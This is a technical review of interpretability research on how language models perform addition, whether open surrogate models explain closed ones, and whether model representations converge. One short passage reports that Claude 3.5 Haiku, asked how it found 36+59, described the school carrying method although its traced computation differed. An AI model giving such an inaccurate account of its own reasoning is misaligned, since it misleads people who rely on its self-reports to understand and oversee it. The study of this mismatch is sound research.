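Between October 2024 and March 2025, three groups published accounts of how language models add small numbers. One found that Llama 3 and other open-weight models use many simple rules of thumb. Another found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, which are also open-weight, represent numbers on a helix. The third, Anthropic, traced the sum 36 + 59 through its own closed commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

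### Rules of thumb in Llama 3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J problems in all four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce these answers in a single step. The researchers used only problems the model solved.

The researchers began with activation patching on single attention heads and feed-forward blocks. In Llama 3 8B, only a few heads mattered, and each copied information about one of the numbers or the operator to the final position. The feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When the researchers set every component outside this circuit to its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's logit came to the highest logit.

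About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each of these neurons for many pairs of numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's logit, and together the rules usually make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

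A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with the problems the rule covers. The researchers defined the rule types after looking at the neurons, so the match rate is partly due to a good choice of types.

The ablations are stronger evidence. When the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so removing one should only partly reduce accuracy. Removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier checkpoint tested. The model therefore does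 not seem to have switched from a different method during training.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how models represent a number. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In the residual stream at a number's position, they found one part that rises steadily with the number and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. They described the vector for a number a as

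h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and this one has four circles. On each circle, the model could add two numbers by adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
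|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight part of the helix can rule out 195. The circles with smaller periods are still useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, where a small error would give the wrong answer, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the circles to guard against such errors. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

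To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and patched in the helix for the first number of another. At the best layer, this raised the second sum's answer by 7.21 logits, or 86% of the 8.34 from patching in the real activations. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

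In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into logits. The researchers also described the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as combinations of the same waves. Replacing the real inputs with these descriptions preserved about 75% of the performance.

They could not find how GPT-J combines the two helices. Adding angles requires products, as in

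cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and they could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's gated feed-forward layers let it use additional methods, so the case for the clock is weakest in the most accurate of the three.

When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 about 74% of the time, which leaves the last digit correct. Failing to carry does not seem to be the cause, since errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

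### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic used a different method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output. They start by training a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, replace the neurons:

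a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)  and  ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed output of that layer's feed-forward block. E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. A feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many features being active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

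The substitute's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller 18-layer model at Anthropic. On a set of moderately difficult predictions, the smaller model's substitute chose the same next token as the model itself only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at every layer to make up the difference, and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from Claude's own run. The corrected copy matches Claude's output exactly on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

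The edges of the graph measure influence. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of the direct paths to t. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, its edge is 1.5. If another feature has an edge of −0.4 to the same target, the two together contribute 1.1. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error term has to stop.

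Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program keeps only the most influential parts, typically a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than Claude itself, they test the graph by changing the features' contributions inside Claude and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

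### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. (A path of intermediate precision also contributes.)

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 30, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Prepare to add | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
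| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The two paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, and Claude gives the right answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, which has the last digit expected from adding 9 to 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence for two separate paths than for an exact account of each digit.

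The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a neuron switches on when its input f is positive, and each of the two numbers makes its own contribution to f. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A neuron that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step before it can have a general feature for a sum of 5. This argument doesn't apply to SwiGLU neurons like those in Llama, which multiply two inputs together, so Llama may not need that step.

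*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude uses the same lookup feature outside plain sums. For instance, the feature was active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

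When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt showed the same features as before, so Claude's explanation did not match its calculation.

### Comparing the three accounts

| | Rules of thumb | Helix | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
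| Basic unit | Neuron | Wave in the residual stream | Transcoder feature |
| How it would describe 36 + 59 | Neurons for sums in the 90s and sums ending in 5 both favour 95 | Angles add up on several circles | "Near 92" and "ends in 5" combine |
| How much it explains | 96% for the circuit in Llama 3 8B | 86% of the patching effect and about 75% of performance with fitted neurons in GPT-J | No overall figure for addition; 21.7% reconstruction error in general |
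| Main gap | How neurons come to recognise a sum | How the two helices combine | Error terms and the choice of where to attend |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. All three accounts broadly agree that attention brings the two numbers together and feed-forward layers compute several partial descriptions of the sum, such as its approximate size and last digit. None found the school method of adding one column at a time and carrying.

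The rules of thumb and the helix probably describe much of the same mechanism in different terms. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why their descriptions differ. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule in one account and a wave with period 10 in the other. The response of a neuron for sums in the 90s looks much like the peak of a wave with period 100.

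Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude that match Nikankin's rules about the inputs and the result, and they also described how these features connect. Some of the important features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves, but others, such as features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, do not fit the four periods of those waves.

It is harder to tell whether Claude uses a lookup table or a clock. A table needs separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, while a clock handles both with the same rotation. Claude's features look like table entries, but the transcoder could be causing this appearance. In an August 2025 review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth shape, such as the helix, into separate pieces because their training preserves information but not geometry. The lookup features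 are therefore weak evidence against a helix in Claude.

The review also points out that an attribution graph shows one calculation, such as 57 + 39, rather than a general method for x + y. This limitation matters less for addition than for most tasks, because Ameisen and colleagues also examined how features respond and connect across all 10,000 two-number sums.

To settle the question, someone could fit a helix to Claude's residual stream and patch it in, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with GPT-J. Outsiders can't do this or rerun the experiment on 36 + 59. Anthropic published interactive graphs, but trying another intervention requires Claude's weights and the transcoder trained on them. Who chooses the examples also matters, because Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

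The open models were a good guide to the broad outline of addition in Claude. The findings are not fully independent, because Anthropic's researchers knew of Nikankin's rules and used similar plots to label Claude's features. The change from 95 to 98 is better evidence, since it does not depend on how anyone labelled a plot. The outline may not extend to models that split numbers into single digits, such as Llama 1 or Gemma 2, because they need extra steps to combine the digits.

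### Attribution graphs for open models

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore the graphs without running the software. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later added Qwen3 4B. By the August review, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site, and EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own versions of the method.

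These replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing, and the small models' behaviour was often less interesting than Claude's. In many cases, error terms took up so much of the graph that researchers could not trace the important steps. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested the method on how GPT-2 chooses a later year, a task whose circuit was already known. It recovered interesting structure, but also found hints that the transcoder may divide the mechanism differently from other methods.

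A substitute can predict better without giving a more complete graph. In one test on GPT-2, further training brought the substitute's predictions closer to the real model's, cutting a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence on the output that could be traced to the input, rather than to error terms, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

This work has used small models partly because of the storage and memory it requires. Storing the activations from all layers of the one-billion-parameter Llama for a billion tokens of text takes more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by computing activations as they need them, but cross-layer transcoders still use a lot of memory because each feature has separate output weights for every later layer.

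The original graphs also do not show why a model attends to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed Claude copying the letter of the right option but not how it had identified 1945 as the answer. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the method to attention patterns. According to the August review, nobody had yet reproduced this extension on open-source models.

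### Sums written in words

A model that can work out "44 + 22" might use the same neurons for "forty-four plus twenty-two", or different ones. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this in 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

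For each format, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the model giving its answer rather than the one it gave when the plus and minus signs were swapped. They took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit, then measured how much each word circuit overlapped with the same model's circuit for digits. The overlap figures below are averages of the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

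| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

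The pattern also held for individual problems. Models rarely solved a word problem without using the digit circuit, but they sometimes used it and still got the answer wrong. To check this without gradients, de Varda and colleagues patched the digit circuit's activations from each word problem into a run on the version with swapped signs. In 32 of 38 combinations of model and language, the model did significantly better on problems where the patch had a larger effect.

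In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit explained about as much of the variation in success as the model's uncertainty about its next token did in English (11.0% versus 11.9%), but much less in Spanish (5.3% versus 20.4%).

These results fit with Claude's use of one lookup feature for both plain sums and journal citations. But de Varda and colleagues compared circuits only within each model, so their study can't show that Llama and Qwen add in the same way. It also identifies which neurons a model uses, but not what they compute. Two formats could share many neurons whether the model adds with rules of thumb, a helix or a lookup table.

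## Testing whether an open model can explain a closed one

Outsiders who want to explain a closed model such as Claude often study an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and hope that the explanation also applies to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026), presents a way to test part of that assumption using only the token probabilities that some commercial interfaces return. The paper's November 2026 revision adds an important qualification to the main result.

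### What two log-probabilities reveal

When a model is about to answer, it holds a final vector z at the last position of the prompt. Each token t in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u_t, and the token's logit is the product z · u_t. The model turns logits into probabilities as follows:

log P(t) = z · u_t − C, where C = log Σ exp(z · u_s)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An outsider who sees only the likeliest few tokens can't work out C, but C is the same for every token, so it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

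log P(true) − log P(false) = (z · u_true − C) − (z · u_false − C) = z · (u_true − u_false)

For example, if the logits are 5 and 3 and C is 5.4, the log-probabilities are −0.4 and −2.4, and the difference is 2. If other tokens become more likely and C rises to 6, both log-probabilities fall by 0.6, but the difference is still 2.

This difference is called the log-odds, ℓ. With v = u_true − u_false, it is simply ℓ = z · v. A single log-probability is not a linear function of z, because C isn't, but the log-odds are. An outsider can therefore measure how far a hidden vector extends in one direction without seeing the vector. (Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of several spellings, such as "true" and "True", which makes the relation approximate.)

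Now suppose someone deletes a sentence from the prompt, and z changes to z′. The change in the log-odds is the sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = (z − z′) · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θ

Here Δz is z − z′ and θ is the angle between Δz and v. If v is (1, 0), a Δz of (0, 10) has an attribution of 0 and a Δz of (1, 0) has an attribution of 1. A deletion can therefore change the model's representation a lot without affecting its answer.

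### Four kinds of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues define fidelity as the squared correlation, r², between a measurement on the surrogate and a measurement on the target (the model being explained). It is 0 if the two measurements are unrelated and 1 if their values lie on a straight line.

| Fidelity | Measured on the surrogate | Measured on the target | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
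| Prediction | Log-odds | Log-odds | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution | Attributions | Attributions | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanistic | Attention, or the size or direction of Δz | The same | Weights |
| Cross-level | Attention, or the size or direction of Δz | Attributions | Log-probabilities |

Cross-level fidelity comes closest to what an outsider wants, which is to look inside an open model and learn what drives a closed one.

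Prediction and attribution can come apart. Suppose two models read a short passage and answer the question "Is swimming allowed in the lake?"

| Passage | Log-odds, model A | Attribution, A | Log-odds, model B | Attribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | – |
| Without "The council lifted its swimming ban in 2019" | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Without "A lifeguard watches the swimmers every summer" | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
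| Without "The lake is 40 metres deep" | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

Both models answer "true" with the same confidence, but A relies on the sentence that mentions the council and B on the one that mentions the lifeguard. Using A to explain B would therefore identify the wrong sentence.

### Eleven models on four benchmarks

The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on their own hardware. They used interfaces to access three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and treated all six as closed. The eleven models form 55 pairs.

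The main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. The others were WinoGrande, in which the model chooses between two ways to fill a blank; ANLI, in which it judges whether one statement follows from another; and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions and the question itself, which gave 27,516 deletions on BoolQ. They also deleted single words. The table shows the median agreement between models.

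| Benchmark | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Surrogate's attention with target's attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, first round | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures use a generalised form of r², and their sizes cannot be compared with those of the other datasets.

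Random variation explains very little of the shortfall in attributions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give slightly different numbers each time they run, but even for that pair, the noisiest of the 55, agreement could still reach about 0.91. Some agreement comes from a sentence's role and position, regardless of its content. On questions where the models gave the same answers, agreement was still 0.175 after attributions were shuffled among sentences with the same role and position. Most of this comes from the question, since deleting it moves almost any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The models share some of their evidence, but well under half of the variation in one model's attributions is predictable from another's.

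An experiment that changed the system prompt instead of deleting text gave a similar result. The researchers tested ten alternative prompts on 400 ANLI questions. Average agreement on predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each new prompt shifted the log-odds was only 0.092. Although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and had an agreement of 0.84 on predictions, their agreement on the shifts was only about 0.10.

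### Attention as evidence

All the models divide their attention among the sentences in nearly the same way, even Qwen 0.5B, whose answers resemble no other model's. But attention in one model is almost no help in predicting which sentences cause another model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, because the measurements that require a model's weights are the most stable across models and the least informative about causes.

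The figure of 0.002 somewhat overstates how badly attention failed. Attention is never negative, but a sentence can shift the answer in either direction, so attention could not have predicted the direction of an effect. When the researchers ignored direction, average attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of the effect, and 14% for passage sentences alone. This is still weak, which fits Xu's finding that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head.

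Other internal measurements did better. Among passage sentences, the distance that a deletion moved the surrogate's final vector explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of the target's attributions. Over all sentences it explained 10.8%, because deleting an instruction moves the vector a lot but changes the answer very little. The direction of movement explained 25.7% of the variation in the signed attributions over all sentences. The simplest method, deleting the same sentence from the surrogate and observing its answer, explained 45.1% and didn't require looking inside the surrogate.

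### Agreement within one correct answer

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is less meaningful than it looks. Suppose two models give log-odds of about +5 when the right answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Their log-odds would have an r² of about 0.92, even though one model's confidence on a particular "true" question wouldn't help predict the other's. This effect doesn't raise the r² for attributions, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes the shared offset.

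Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on subsets of BoolQ.

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs with higher agreement on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

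Among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap closes, and it reverses when both models are also right. The last two rows call for some caution because keeping only the questions both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation. Even so, the table undermines the paper's claim that models agree on the answer but often disagree on why. An attribution fidelity of 0.451 is low enough to make a surrogate unreliable, but there is no good evidence that models disagree more about reasons than about answers.

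The workshop abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* described agreement on predictions as "necessary but insufficient" for transferring an explanation. The revised abstract keeps only "insufficient", which fits the new table better.

Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, the rankings by prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity had a correlation of 0.94. This may not hold for other tasks. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) used surrogates to find which text had led an AI agent to act. Two Granite models reproduced the actions of an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B much less often than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, yet they ranked the relevant sources higher. But the study compared the results with annotated sources, and a surrogate could do well on that test just by being good at spotting relevant text. The study also tested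 only five combinations of models.

### Using Qwen to explain GPT-4o

Averages over a benchmark hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether a user could tell in advance when to trust a surrogate, using Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. They calculated how strongly the most helpful sentence in the passage supported Qwen's own answer. In the lake example, this support is 3.5 for model A.

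For the third of BoolQ questions with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. On the high-support questions, a sentence chosen at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Matching words, which requires no model, would therefore achieve much of Qwen's success, but not all of it.

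The same rule worked for all six closed targets, with match rates of 76–86% on high-support questions and 43–53% on the rest. It also worked with Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate. On Qwen's high-support questions, a typical pair of closed models agreed 78% of the time, so Qwen matched a closed model about as often as another closed model would have.

The surrogate model's confidence could not replace support as a predictor of whether it would match the closed models. Qwen matched them slightly less often on the third of questions where it was most confident (57%) than on the rest (61%). This may be because a model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

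This happens often when the right answer is "false". A passage usually states a true fact in one sentence, but a reader may judge a claim false because the passage never mentions it. No single deletion can reveal that. Qwen answered "true" on more than four fifths of the high-support questions, and support was a much weaker guide when the model answered "false".

The surrogate was least helpful for explaining the closed model's mistakes. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on high-support questions. When Qwen made the same mistake, the figure was 66–80%. Before using the surrogate to investigate why GPT-4o got something wrong, it therefore helps to check that the surrogate gets it wrong too.

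### Models and explanations outside the test

The study covers questions with a few fixed answers. Most people use language models to write longer text, which has no single pair of tokens to compare. Deleting a sentence can also leave a passage that reads strangely, and that strangeness may affect a model's output along with the missing information.

More fundamentally, attribution shows which inputs a model relies on, but not how the model processes them. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it with different attention heads, or use similar circuits but weigh the sentences differently. High attribution fidelity would therefore not show that GPT-4o contains a circuit found in Qwen. Testing that would require patching activations in both models.

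Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these return no log-probabilities, which the method needs. It therefore can't be applied to the models most people would now want to understand. The interfaces that did return log-probabilities gave at most 19 per answer. When a model was nearly certain, the less likely answer could be missing from the list, and the researchers had to exclude that case. For a typical pair that included GPT-4.1, this removed a quarter of the BoolQ deletions.

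The closed models may also have changed during the work. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with attributions collected about two months earlier. Because of this versioning problem, a surrogate tested against a closed model may need to be tested again a few months later.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a well-known reason to expect surrogates to work. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with text and images as two kinds of shadow that the same world would cast.

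The paper gives three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper acknowledges that its mathematical argument strictly holds only if each kind of data carries all the relevant information about the world, which a photograph's caption does not.

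Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because their dimensions have different meanings. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as similar. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "puppy" in one model and "wolf", "puppy" and "leash" in another, the overlap is two thirds. They measured this overlap between language models given captions and vision models given the matching pictures. It rose as the language models improved, but reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflects strong alignment with noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

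Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the paper's four authors, told the magazine he thought they were wrong.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. Wider vectors produce more chance similarity. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues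 corrected for this by shuffling the inputs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models' representations still matched in which inputs were near neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove the trend, so whether the overall geometry converges is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share the structure of relations between inputs, but not the exact distances.

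*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raised a different problem. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 captioned pictures. With so few to choose from, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not finer detail. But models trained on the same kind of data still agreed with each other, so this objection does little to weaken the case for using one language model to study another.

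*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models' representations converge as overwhelming, but notes that nobody agrees on what they are converging to. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two models can look the same on a small sample if any linear transformation may be used to match them, while almost no two will match if all distances must be exactly equal.

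### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026) studied only language models, so their results bear more directly on surrogates. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, they compared 16 open models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this is right, an explanation of how a surrogate processes a question should transfer better than an explanation of how it produces the answer.

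The high score for the early layers is weaker evidence of shared learning than it seems, because much of the similarity comes from the transformer design. Models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang also used an uncorrected score on a few hundred problems at a time, with vectors thousands of numbers long, the conditions Gröger and colleagues warned about. This could inflate the early layers' score, but it doesn't readily explain the large drop in later layers.

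They also tested whether models share information about whether they are correct. A classifier trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing that information changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of predictions. As with attention, information can be present in several models without affecting any of them much.

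Chlenski and colleagues' results are compatible with a modest form of convergence. Two models can treat the same passages as similar and still rely on different sentences to answer a question. What their results rule out is a very close match. Suppose a matrix A turned the surrogate's final vector into the target's, so that z_T = A z_S, and also matched the directions that separate "true" from "false", so that Aᵀv_T = c v_S for some number c. Then

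ℓ_T = z_T · v_T = (A z_S) · v_T = z_S · (Aᵀv_T) = c ℓ_S

The target's log-odds and attributions would always be the surrogate's multiplied by c, and both kinds of fidelity would equal 1.

### Moving directions and features between models

Researchers can also test for shared representations by taking a steering direction or a probe from one model and using it in another. A steering direction is a vector they add to the residual stream to push the output a certain way, such as towards French. A probe is a vector whose dot product with the activations gives a score for detecting a concept.

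*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) explains why the two need different treatment. The method runs the same neutral text through models A and B and fits a matrix M that predicts B's activations from A's. A steering direction w in A becomes Mw in B. A probe has to give the same score as before, so it needs the matrix R that predicts A's activations from B's. Leaving out constant terms,

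w · h_A ≈ w · (R h_B) = (Rᵀw) · h_B

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. For example, suppose B doubles A's first number and halves its second. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). If B's activations were only a rotation of A's, the two rules would give the same vector.

A rotation may be a fair approximation of the mapping between two models for some concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation. The study fits the rotation on one set of concepts, then uses it to steer a second model with the first model's vectors for other concepts. This is a stricter test than using a more flexible map, because a rotation can't stretch one model's space to fit another's.

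Transfer between model sizes had already worked in part. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), steering vectors from small models influenced larger ones after a linear mapping. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that set the language of the reply from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between, a split that an average over languages would have hidden. Both models belong to the same family, so this experiment did not test transfer between families.

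Two papers from 2026 work across model families. One, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describes each steering direction by its relation to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. It averages these descriptions across several source models, then uses the average and a new model's activations on the anchors to rebuild the direction in that model. The method requires no labelled examples of the behaviour for the new model.

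*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does something similar for features. It translates the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models into a common space and trains one sparse autoencoder there, with 32,768 features. The autoencoder left 13–15% of the variation unexplained in those four models and 11% in OLMo, which it had not been trained on. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared lists of the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. For the median feature, 57% of the inputs on either list were on both. This is far more overlap than Nandan and colleagues found for single neurons, but the translation into a common space had already brought the models closer together.

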